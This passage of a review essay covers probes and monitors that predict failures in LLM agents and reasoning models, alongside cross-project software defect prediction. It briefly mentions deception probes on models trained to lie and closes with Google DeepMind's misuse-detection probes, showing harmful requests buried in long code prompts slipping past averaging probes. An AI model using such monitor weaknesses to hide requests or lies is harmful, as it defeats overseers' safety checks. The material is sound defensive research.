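Finding the step that ruined an attempt was harder. Such steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find the ruinous step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. On the 8B model, the only type of probe they tested scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

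These results may understate what the activations contain. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups. The labels were noisy because they came from 4 to 16 continuations at every second step, and two sets of labels disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of the 815 attempts compared. For about half of the attempts, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier one.

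### Few tasks have mixed outcomes

Within-task AUROC has its own weakness because it ignores tasks whose runs all succeed or all fail. This excludes between 59% and 78% of model–task pairs in the five sets of agent runs. Among the rest, tasks with an even mix of successes and failures have the most influence. With ten runs per task, a task that the agent solves five times contributes 25 success–failure pairs, while one that it solves nine times contributes nine.

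The number of attempts also affects which tasks count. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is:

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If the model solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. A study with few attempts per task will miss most of the rare failures on easy tasks, where Bulut found the clearest early signal. These may also be the failures users least expect.

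### When stopping a run saves money

A failing run can use a lot of computation before it ends, so several groups have tried to stop such runs early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the benefit by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting the tasks solved under each stopping policy.

Choosing the right tasks greatly increased the number solved. With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen solved 53 of the 500 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 167 when tasks were ranked by how often the other model had solved them, divided by the task's average token use. That was close to the 173 solved with a policy that used the true success rates. The token averages came from the complete set of recorded runs, which a team wouldn't have in advance, so the real benefit would be smaller.

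Stopping runs early did not help. On Laguna, one policy took tasks in order and stopped a run if a monitor predicted after five turns that it would fail. Depending on the budget, this policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than a policy that chose tasks well. Adding the monitor to the better policy made it slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The researchers simulated monitors of different quality to find out how good one would have to be for stopping runs to help. On Laguna, the threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Real monitors at that stage scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of two to ten million tokens.

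A hypothetical example shows why a monitor needs to be so accurate. Suppose a team has chosen its tasks well, so that 60 of 100 runs would succeed, and it stops every run the monitor flags. A monitor that flags 50% of failing runs and 45% of successful ones has an AUROC of 0.525, and would stop 20 failing runs and 27 successful ones. A monitor that flags 84% of failing runs and 16% of successful ones has an AUROC of 0.84, and would stop about 34 failing runs and ten successful ones. The team would still lose ten solutions, and would save only the unfinished part of the 34 failing runs.

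### Restarting instead of giving up

The calculation could change if the agent gets another try. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), including Tim Menzies from the NASA study, tested this on 147,002 coding runs in *Continue or Restart?*. They measured each run at 20,000 tokens. By then, the agent had run a test in 88% of the runs in their main collection and edited code in a third of them. The within-task AUROC was still about 0.50, even for a small language model they had trained specifically to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same task. Their main collection is SWE-rebench, so this partly repeats the earlier result instead of confirming it independently.

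They then simulated stopping the lower-scoring half of the runs and starting again, with a total limit of 75,000 tokens. For one combination of agent and model, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting solved 20.7% and used 69,900. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 comparisons. Half of those comparisons had limits so tight that a new run could rarely finish, but continuing also did better in 111 of the 112 comparisons at the two higher limits.

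The predictor did appear useful when Srinivasan and colleagues compared it with restarting runs at random. With the predictor, the agent solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks. They attributed 1.75 points of this advantage to which tasks the policy stopped and 0.24 to which runs it stopped within a task. The predictor mostly stopped runs on hard tasks, which were unlikely to succeed anyway. Researchers who used only random restarts as a baseline would have mistaken this for an ability to spot failing runs.

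Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, had more success by keeping the work from the interrupted run. The new run starts with a clean history but can look at the old run's code edits and use or discard them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, this raised the share that one Qwen model solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the system also ignores alarms during the first 20 steps. It learned partly from the results of tests during the run. Both choices fit the evidence that the useful information comes late. But most of the gain came from keeping the edits. Restarting runs at random while keeping their edits would show how much the monitor adds.

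The largest reported token savings come from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used activation probes to check runs after each of the first six rounds. It set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would succeed passed every check. Stopping the runs that failed a check saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens in a text-based crafting game and 54.9% on a simulated shopping site. Monitors that used only the agent's behaviour saved less. In the crafting game, the probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round.

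That AUROC is pooled across tasks. The researchers kept all runs of a task on the same side of each split, so the probe couldn't memorise individual tasks, but it could still learn what hard tasks have in common. They had four or eight runs of every task, enough to calculate a within-task AUROC, but did not report one. Their models were also small (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), and weak models may fail more visibly. The probes may well have detected some failing runs, but the published figures don't show how many.

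Stopping a run saves tokens either way. But if the savings come from recognising hard tasks, a team could save more by never starting those runs. The 90% figure could also mislead some users. Suppose easy tasks account for 90 of every 100 successes and hard tasks for the other ten. A monitor that stops every run on a hard task then preserves 90% of successes overall, but none on hard tasks.

### When difficulty is the useful information

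A difficulty score is the right tool for some purposes, such as deciding how many attempts to make. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how concentrated a model's probabilities are on a few next tokens, which people often treat as a sign that an answer is right. They found that this measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. Information about difficulty was available early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness came mostly near the end.

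The method used each signal where it was strongest. Certainty at the start of a response, the difficulty signal, determined how many more responses to generate. Certainty near the end determined how much each response counted in a vote on the answer. Compared with always generating 256 responses and taking a simple majority, the method used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. Most of the reduction in tokens came from the difficulty signal.

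Another use is to shorten benchmark runs. *EarlyEval* trains one predictor of success and one of failure on earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark. It stops a new run as soon as either predictor is confident enough, and records the predicted result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the system uses 13% to 26% fewer steps and that 89% to 97% of its predictions are correct. For this use, the predictors can rely on either the task or the run, as long as the final score is accurate. The risk is that a new agent may solve tasks that all the earlier agents failed. A predictor that has mostly learned which tasks are hard would stop those runs and record them as failures, so the benchmark would underrate the agent on the tasks where it had improved.

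## The 622 cross-project predictions and the benchmarks that followed

A predictor trained on earlier agents can be wrong about a new one. Defect researchers face a similar problem with new software projects, which have no record of past defects to train on. Developers can instead train a predictor on another project's record, which researchers call cross-project prediction. This works only if the metrics relate to defects in much the same way in both projects.

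### Twelve systems and 622 pairs

Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-project defect prediction*, tested the idea on 12 systems. Four were open source (Firefox, Eclipse, Derby and Tomcat) and eight were Microsoft products, including Internet Explorer and SQL Server. The 28 datasets included several versions of some systems, and each covered either files or larger components. The predictors used six metrics, such as the share of recently added lines and the number of pre-release bugs found per line.

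The researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another in 622 combinations. They left out invalid combinations, such as using Eclipse 3.0 to predict defects in the older Eclipse 2.1. A prediction counted as a success if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 of the 622 predictions (3.4%) succeeded.

For some pairs of projects, prediction failed in only one direction. A predictor trained on Firefox found defects in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. In the other direction, precision was 0.54 and recall was 0.04. At these rates, the Firefox predictor flagged about 116 modules for every 100 defective ones in Internet Explorer, while the Internet Explorer predictor flagged about seven for every 100 defective ones in Firefox.

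So the second predictor may have failed partly because its threshold was far too high for Firefox. Precision and recall at one threshold can't show whether the defective Firefox modules still ranked near the top. The deception probes had a similar problem with models trained to lie. Their balanced accuracy fell sharply, but their AUROC was still 0.75. Zimmermann left the cause of the asymmetry to future work, including whether other metrics would remove it.

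### Why a similar project was not enough

Firefox and Internet Explorer are both browsers, so a team might have expected a defect model trained on one to work well on the other. To find out which similarities mattered, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two projects in each pair on traits such as domain, programming language and development process. They then ran 375 statistical tests, corrected for multiple comparisons. The table shows some of the results.

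| Trait | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher |
| Same programming languages | No clear effect | Lower | Higher |
| Both open source | No clear effect | Lower | Higher |
| Both for end users | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
| Both use code reviews | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Both use C or C++ | Higher | Higher | Lower |

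Sharing a domain improved only accuracy, and a predictor can become more accurate by flagging fewer modules, even if it then misses more defects. The results for projects that shared a language and for pairs of open-source projects fit this pattern.

The traits that raised both precision and recall look more promising, but it is hard to tell which ones mattered. All eight closed-source systems came from Microsoft, so any two of them shared a company and probably many tools and habits. The 622 pairs also reused the same 28 datasets, so one unusual project could affect dozens of results. Zimmermann and colleagues built decision trees to help teams choose a training project based on its traits, but the best group in the recall tree had a recall of only 0.73.

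Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction*, note another asymmetry in the 2009 results, where models trained on open-source projects predicted defects in closed-source projects better than the other way round. A team therefore can't assume that if a model trained on one project works well on another, the reverse will also be true.

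### Selecting similar modules

A team can combine several projects and keep only the modules that resemble its own, instead of looking for one similar project. Turhan, Menzies and colleagues developed this method, described in *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, after working with a Turkish software company that had no defect records. They had trained a predictor on NASA data and applied it to the company's code. The company looked at the flagged code, found bugs and asked for more studies.

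Turhan and colleagues ran a controlled test on seven NASA projects, which they treated as separate companies because different teams had built them at different sites. For each project, they trained one naive Bayes classifier on 90% of its own modules and another on all the modules of the other six projects. They tested both classifiers on the remaining 10%. With the project's own data, median recall was 75% and the median false-alarm rate was 29%. With the other projects' data, recall rose to 97%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 64%. They showed these results to five groups of users, and none could accept so many false alarms.

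They suspected that the combined data contained too many modules unlike those in the target project. For example, data about a complicated search algorithm may be useless for predicting defects in a function that adds two numbers. They therefore selected the training data in four steps:

1. Measure every module in the target project. This requires no defect labels.
2. For each of these modules, find the ten modules from other projects with the most similar metrics. Similarity here means a short Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the metrics.
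3. Combine the selected modules and remove repeats, since one module can be a close match for several others.
4. Train the classifier on a random 90% of what remains.

With 50 modules to score, for instance, the selected set would contain at most 500. The method uses the test modules' metrics but not their labels, so it doesn't cause leakage.

The selection greatly reduced false alarms. On CM1, the software for a spacecraft instrument, the median false-alarm rate fell from 91% to 33%, while recall fell from over 90% to 82%. Without selection, the classifier flagged sound modules almost as often as defective ones. A change of threshold alone therefore can't explain the improvement on CM1, because it can't create a large gap between recall and the false-alarm rate if the ranking is close to random.

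Still, the project's own data gave better results overall. Turhan and colleagues recommend using selected data from other projects only while the company collects its own defect records, and they found that a few months of records could be enough. Similar metrics don't guarantee similar risks, since two functions with the same length and complexity may come from teams that test very differently. In a study of defect prediction for code changes, Kamei and colleagues (2015) found that cross-project predictors tend to work best with carefully selected training data.

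### Putting metrics on the same scale

Standardisation keeps all the training modules but adjusts their metrics. Suppose modules average 100 lines in the training project and 50 in the target project. A module of 80 lines is short for the first project and long for the second, so a rule learned from one may be wrong for the other. A method by Watanabe and colleagues from 2008 corrects for the difference in averages. In the version that later researchers tested, it changes each metric of each training module like this:

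adjusted value = original value × (mean in target project / mean in training project)

A training module of 80 lines then counts as 40. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed a variant in 2009 that takes logarithms of the metrics and shifts them so that the two projects have the same median. This has much the same effect as multiplying by a ratio of medians, and a few enormous modules distort a median less easily than a mean.

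Both methods assume, perhaps wrongly, that the difference between the projects is one of scale and is unrelated to defects. If the target project has more defects because its modules are longer, standardisation removes part of the evidence. Matching the averages also doesn't match the base rates, so the predicted probabilities can still be too high or too low.

### A comparison of 24 approaches

By 2015, researchers had proposed many such methods and tested them on different data with different measures. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) reimplemented 24 of the methods and ran them on 86 software products from five data collections. They removed other versions of the target product from the training data, so that a predictor couldn't learn from the same project's past.

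The original ranking combined AUROC, MCC and two other measures. The 2009 standardisation method came first. Turhan and colleagues' selection method and the 2008 standardisation method were also in the top four. The benchmark showed no consistent improvement over the selection method, although later papers had often reported beating it. A random forest trained on all the other projects' data, with no selection or standardisation, ranked above 16 of the 24 approaches.

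The exact order of the approaches is less certain than these results suggest. Herbold and colleagues recalculated the rank scores in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017). The original analysis had sorted approaches into three groups by their distance from the best and the worst, so two approaches with almost equal results could end up in different groups. A later benchmark by Herbold starts a new group only where the gap between neighbours in the ranking is large enough. The change in grouping affects comparisons between approaches but not the precision or recall of any prediction.

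The choice of test data also affected the scores. Many studies had used a small selection of products from a larger collection. Herbold and colleagues found that average MCC was 0.21 on ten such products and 0.18 on the full set of 62, while average F1 was 0.36 and 0.32. AUROC hardly differed. A new method tested only on the smaller set could seem better than an older one tested on all 62 products, even if the two were equally good.

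Hosseini and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and were similarly cautious. They found that methods for adapting the training data generally raised recall but lowered precision, and they concluded that cross-project prediction needed more research before anyone could rely on it. They do mention some successes in industry with predictors that used data from very different domains.

### Were the thresholds too strict?

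The 3.4% success rate may be due as much to the criterion as to the predictors. At a precision and recall of 0.75, a predictor raises one false alarm for every three correct flags. The false-alarm rate needed to meet this standard depends on how common defects are, falling from 25% when half of all modules are defective to below 3% when only one in ten is.

Predictors trained on a project's own history often fail the same test. Zimmermann lists the results of six such predictors from an earlier study. Only two, based on recent code changes and on organisational structure, had both precision and recall above 75%. The other four had recall between 54% and 70%.

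Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012) made a related objection in *Recalling the "imprecision" of cross-project defect prediction*. According to Herbold, they found that cross-project predictors can look very different when the evaluation accounts for inspection effort. Their measure covers every possible level of inspection effort instead of one threshold.

The 2017 benchmark partly tests the objection, because Herbold and colleagues tried both the original criterion and a looser one requiring a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.5. The table shows how many of the 86 products met each criterion. The figure of 18.8 is an average over ten repetitions.

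| Predictor | Original criterion | Looser criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Best cross-project approach | 4 | 18.8 |
| Flag every module | 4 | 18 |
| Best classifier trained on the product's own data | 11 | 19 |

Cross-project prediction looked more successful under the looser criterion, but so did flagging every module as defective. Flagging every module gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the proportion of modules that are defective, so it does well whenever most modules are defective. In one release of the Java program Xalan, 99% of the modules were defective, so flagging everything met even the original criterion, although it would not help anyone decide what to inspect.

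Across all approaches and classifiers, 0.8% of the results met the original criterion and 4.6% met the looser one. On ten products, at least one cross-project approach met the original criterion, but nine of those products had fewer than 100 modules, so luck had more influence on their results.

The objection is therefore partly right. The original criterion makes cross-project prediction look unusually bad, although much of the difficulty affects all defect prediction. Even the classifier trained on a product's own data met the criterion on only 11 of 86 products, and that test used cross-validation, which tends to overstate performance. But loosening the criterion doesn't show that the cross-project predictors are useful, because they barely beat a rule that uses no information about individual modules.

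### When flagging everything costs less

In *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, Herbold (2018) examined cost directly, testing 26 approaches on 67 products from two data collections with three measures.

In the cost measure that depends on a threshold, a missed defect counts 15 times as much as a false alarm. Another measure is the share of defects found by inspecting 20% of the code. The last, which Rahman and colleagues used, is the area under a curve of defects found against code inspected. The table gives averages for the 62 products in one collection and the five in the other. For the selection and standardisation methods, it uses the classifier that did best on each measure.

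| Approach | Average cost, 62 products | Average cost, 5 products | Defects found in 20% of code, 62 products | Defects found in 20% of code, 5 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.53 | 0.72 | 34% | 32% |
| Genetic program from 2010 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 27% | 31% |
| Selection of similar modules | 3.88 | 1.19 | 32% | 33% |
| Standardisation by medians | 2.92 | 1.49 | 34% | 35% |
| Flag at random | 3.84 | 2.48 | 26% | 25% |

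Flagging everything as defective ranked best overall. The genetic program, which evolves a formula for spotting defects, ranked above it on one cost measure in the smaller collection, but its average cost there was still higher. The ranking by cost had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a ranking by AUROC, F1, MCC and a similar measure, so those scores would be almost no help to a team trying to choose a predictor that would save it money.

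The result depends heavily on the assumed costs and the base rate, however. If a module has a probability p of being defective, flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the flag is wasted only if the module is sound. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of 15p. Flagging is cheaper when:

1 − p < 15p, or p > 1/16 ≈ 6%

In the two collections, 34% and 17% of modules were defective. A predictor could therefore save money only by identifying modules with a risk below about 6%. The usual threshold of 50% is much too high for these costs, and the 2017 benchmark did not adjust thresholds. If the classifiers in the 2018 benchmark also kept their usual thresholds, some may have done badly because they flagged too few modules, even if their rankings of modules were useful. The second-best approach overall fits this explanation, because Herbold had set it to aim for a recall of 100%.

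Flagging every module becomes a very bad policy when defects are rarer. The next table applies the same costs to PC2, a NASA dataset in which 23 of 5,589 modules are defective.

| Policy for PC2 | False alarms | Missed defective modules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 5,566 | 0 | 5,566 |
| Naive Bayes | 779 | 6 | 869 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 23 | 345 |

Flagging nothing is cheapest here. Naive Bayes would be cheaper only if a missed defect cost at least 46 times as much as a false alarm, and flagging everything would be cheapest only if it cost about 800 times as much. Herbold cites estimates of 15 to 50 for this ratio in ordinary software, but it could be far higher for a fault that destroys a spacecraft.

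The other two measures don't have this problem with thresholds, since they depend only on the order of inspection. When modules have the same score, Herbold's benchmark puts the smallest first, a rule that Rahman and colleagues had proposed. The "flag everything" baseline gives every module the same score, so on these measures it ranks all modules from smallest to largest. This can work well because small modules take little effort to inspect.

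The 2018 results therefore address only part of Rahman and colleagues' objection. No published approach did significantly better than this simple baseline, even on their measure. But Herbold left out predictors trained on a project's own data, partly because cross-validation would have overestimated their performance, so the benchmark can't show whether a project's own data would have saved more money than data from other projects.

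### Confidence in a new project

A team without local defect labels might hope to judge from a predictor's confidence whether it works on the new project. A prediction is confident if the probability is close to 0% or 100%, and uncertain if it is close to 50%. In 2026, *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* tested whether higher average confidence goes along with better predictions, first within projects and then across them.

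Within projects, classifiers with higher average confidence tended to rank modules better and raise fewer false alarms. Across 16 classifiers and 36 datasets, average confidence had a correlation of 0.44 with AUROC and −0.48 with the false-alarm rate. It had almost no correlation with F1, which combines precision and recall.

For the cross-project test, the researchers trained each classifier on one dataset and applied it to another from the same collection, without selecting or standardising modules to suit the target. The three collections had five, 12 and 15 datasets, so there were 362 possible ordered pairs. The researchers then checked which correlations had changed direction.

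Most of the changes involved calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the true share of defects. If a predictor gives each of 100 modules a 30% risk and about 30 are defective, it is well calibrated for those modules. In PROMISE, the largest collection, the correlation between confidence and calibration error was −0.21 within projects and 0.23 across projects, so more confident predictions tended to have smaller errors within projects but larger errors across them. A team that trusted confident predictions across projects would therefore be slightly more likely to rely on the wrong probabilities.

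One possible reason is that the projects have different base rates, which distorts the predicted probabilities much as resampling does. The classifier calculates its confidence from these same probabilities, so confidence can't reveal the error.

The researchers examined 45 correlations in each collection. Fifteen reversed in AEEEM (the smallest collection), five in PROMISE and two in the NASA data. Of these 22 reversals, 17 involved calibration. But the count overstates the number of separate findings, because the 45 correlations come from pairing five measures of uncertainty with nine measures of performance and calibration. Because there are only two possible outcomes, all five uncertainty measures depend on the same predicted probability and usually agree, so the 15 reversals in AEEEM may represent only about three separate relationships.

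The NASA results are also less stable than the two reversals suggest. The study reports a within-project correlation between confidence and AUROC of 0.49 in one part but −0.07 in its comparison with cross-project results, perhaps because the two analyses combined the classifiers differently. The cross-project correlation was −0.34. If 0.49 is the correct within-project figure, this relationship reversed too, and more confident classifiers ranked modules worse in a new project.

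All these correlations compare whole datasets and are fairly weak, so a team can't use them to decide whether to trust a confident prediction about a particular module. The researchers recommend checking transferred probabilities again on the target project, but that requires some local defect labels, which the team lacked to begin with. The team could use the few months of records that Turhan and colleagues suggest collecting to test the borrowed predictor and later to train a replacement, as long as it uses different modules for each.

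## Correctness probes on new datasets and longer reasoning

Developers train a probe on questions with known answers, then want to use it on other questions or on the next version of the model. This problem is much like cross-project prediction, where 3.4% of the attempts made in 2009 succeeded. The probes from Lugoloobi and colleagues are a good starting point because the researchers tested them on familiar questions and at several lengths of reasoning.

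### Predicting success before the first token

Prediction with these probes takes little compute because the model only has to read the question once, without writing anything. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the probes with two baselines that use only the text of the question. One is based on the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, is based on which words occur, with more weight given to words that are rare in other questions.

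On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems with 5,000 test questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.761 for TF-IDF and 0.68 for question length. On programming problems, the probe for a small coding model scored 0.91, compared with 0.86 for TF-IDF. The activations add information beyond vocabulary, but on MATH, TF-IDF's improvement over chance was about three quarters as large as the probe's.

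These prompt-only probes measure some form of difficulty, though not quite the difficulty that people experience. One of the datasets, from the AMC school mathematics competitions, includes difficulty scores based on students' results. The probes predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, better than those scores did.

### Choosing a model for each question

Difficulty is the right information for deciding which model should answer a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose among five options: two models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B with low, medium or high reasoning, which controls how much it writes before answering. Each option had its own probe. For every question, they picked the option with the highest value of:

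predicted chance of success − λ × cost

Cost is scaled between 0 and 1, and a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. The table shows results on MATH, where each option's answer was the majority vote of five attempts.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
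| Probes, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probes, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ at 0.10, the probes match the accuracy of the most expensive option and save about 70% of its cost. Using medium reasoning for every question would save about as much but lose 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with that policy, the probes raise accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 35 of the 5,000 questions, and cost 7% more. The 70% figure comes from trying many values of λ on the test questions, whereas a team using the probes would have to choose λ in advance.

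The result with λ = 0 is better evidence for the probes. Using them was more accurate than any single option and cost 35% less than high reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the probes helped little. One of the small models got 94.5% right on its own for $0.43, while using the probes cost $0.47 for the same accuracy.

All these tests used questions from the same datasets as the training questions. After training a probe, a team may change the task, prompt format, model version, or amount of reasoning. Each change can cause a different problem, and fixing one may not help with another.

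### A new reasoning budget

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that linear probes get worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer. Between low and high reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 0.76 at high reasoning. They conclude that the signal is still in the activations but that a linear probe can no longer extract all of it.

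The averages hide where this happened. The accuracy figures are for MATH alone, but the AUROCs are averages over three datasets. Here they are separately:

| Test set | Questions | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
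| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

On MATH, the linear probe did not get worse. More than 80% of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. At high reasoning the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. The nonlinear probe's recovery also comes entirely from those two failures, since it was worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

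The AMC problems, with 2,975 in the test set, give stronger evidence of a decline. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at low reasoning to 0.735 at medium and 0.691 at high, while accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. Hundreds of failures remained at high reasoning, so the drop is not due to just a few problems. When the researchers instead predicted how often the model would solve each AMC problem, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The nonlinear probe did worse here too, at 0.11.

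One possible explanation is that a longer answer gives the model more chances to make or correct a mistake after the prompt, where this kind of probe can't detect it. Another is that the probe had too few failures to learn from. The AMC training set has only 640 problems, so if the model failed on them as often as on the test problems, the set included about 250 failures at low reasoning and about 100 at high. The MATH training set has 6,000 problems and would still have supplied nearly 500 failures. That might be why the probe held up on MATH, and if so, more training problems would help.

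Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each reasoning level, so their results don't show what happens when a team raises the level and keeps the old probe. The old probe would probably overestimate the chance of failure, since the failure rate on the AMC problems fell from 40% to 16% as the reasoning level rose.

### A new task

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first broad tests of whether correctness probes work on new tasks. The tests covered four small models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The probes used activations from the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They worked well when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, with an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics for one Mistral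 model.

They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but a simple baseline usually did about as well, which weakens the evidence for a general signal of truth. The baseline was the model's lowest raw score (its "logit") for any token of the answer. The probes beat it mainly when the two tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts.

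Even these results make the probes look better than they would on a new task without labels. If a probe ranked right answers as riskier than wrong ones, Orgad and colleagues reversed its score, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether the activations contain related information, but a team without labels for the new task wouldn't know to do it. The researchers also chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which again requires labels.

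The models are now old, and the study doesn't rule out probes that cover many tasks. Lugoloobi and colleagues later found that transfer between GSM8K and MATH varied widely across models. Before using a probe on a new task, a team should at least compare it with the model's token probabilities.

### A new prompt format

Probes are more likely to work on a new dataset when the task stays the same and only its presentation changes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, plain additions of three-digit numbers. They trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the sum. The probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit of the sum would be right.

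The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to word problems that the model solved step by step, writing each step as an equation. Accuracy was about 85%, close to that of probes trained on the word problems themselves. When the model could write its steps in ordinary language, the best probe, from a set trained on a wider range of numbers, reached 72%. That is the highest accuracy from any layer, so accuracy for a layer chosen in advance may be lower.

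These tests contained about as many wrong steps as right ones, so guessing would score 50%. In the actual step-by-step answers, only about 6% of the correctly formatted equations were wrong. If 85% accuracy means a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, about 26% of flagged steps would be wrong at that base rate. This may be acceptable because a false alarm does little harm here. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 12% of the wrong ones, and with most wordings of the request it changed none of the right ones.

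#### Using the model's own method

The strongest evidence that failure prediction can survive a change of format comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. An ordinary probe may use any activation that happens to go along with right answers in the training data. Huang and colleagues instead looked for activations that the model uses to work out its answer. They call their best method counterfactual simulation. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the method works roughly like this:

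1. Write down the steps of a correct solution. Here the model should compare the price with each limit and answer yes if it passes both comparisons.
2. Find the part of the activations that holds the result of a step. The test is to copy that part from one question to another and see whether the answer changes as it should.
3. Given a new question, copy the same part of its activations into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
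4. Count how often this reproduces the model's answer to the new question. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the model used its usual method and that its answer is right.

They tested ten changes that kept the underlying task the same, mostly on Llama 3 8B. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of them. For four of the changes, the table compares it with a probe on the last token of the prompt. In the name task, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" and has to continue with "Anna".

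| Task and change | Probe, original format | Probe, new format | Counterfactual simulation, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different language | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The first row is a reason to be cautious about ordinary probes. Changing the currency doesn't affect which number is larger, and the model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%, but the probe lost most of its ability to rank the failures.

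Counterfactual simulation also needs no examples of wrong answers, which is a great advantage when failures are rare. But it requires knowing how the model solves the task, which is feasible for comparing prices but much harder for writing software. It also requires running the model several times for each prediction, and it can depend on knowing exactly how to read the answer. On the currency test, a version that compared only the first few tokens of the output scored 0.624, no better than the ordinary probe.

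These results are compatible with those of Orgad and colleagues, who changed the task itself. A mechanism for comparing prices can still work when the currency changes, but it has no obvious use in answering a trivia question.

#### Very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. These probes predict misuse by the user rather than a wrong answer, but they too have to work on prompts unlike their training data. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and also tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of code.

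| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe failed because it averages its score over the whole prompt. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt gets 1/9,000 of the weight in that average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still spreads the weight across the whole prompt.

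One fix is to score short stretches of the prompt and keep the highest score, so that harmless code can't dilute the request. But a longer prompt has more stretches that could score high by chance. The linear version flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, and another design flagged 82%. Combining attention with windows of ten tokens avoided most of these false alarms. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

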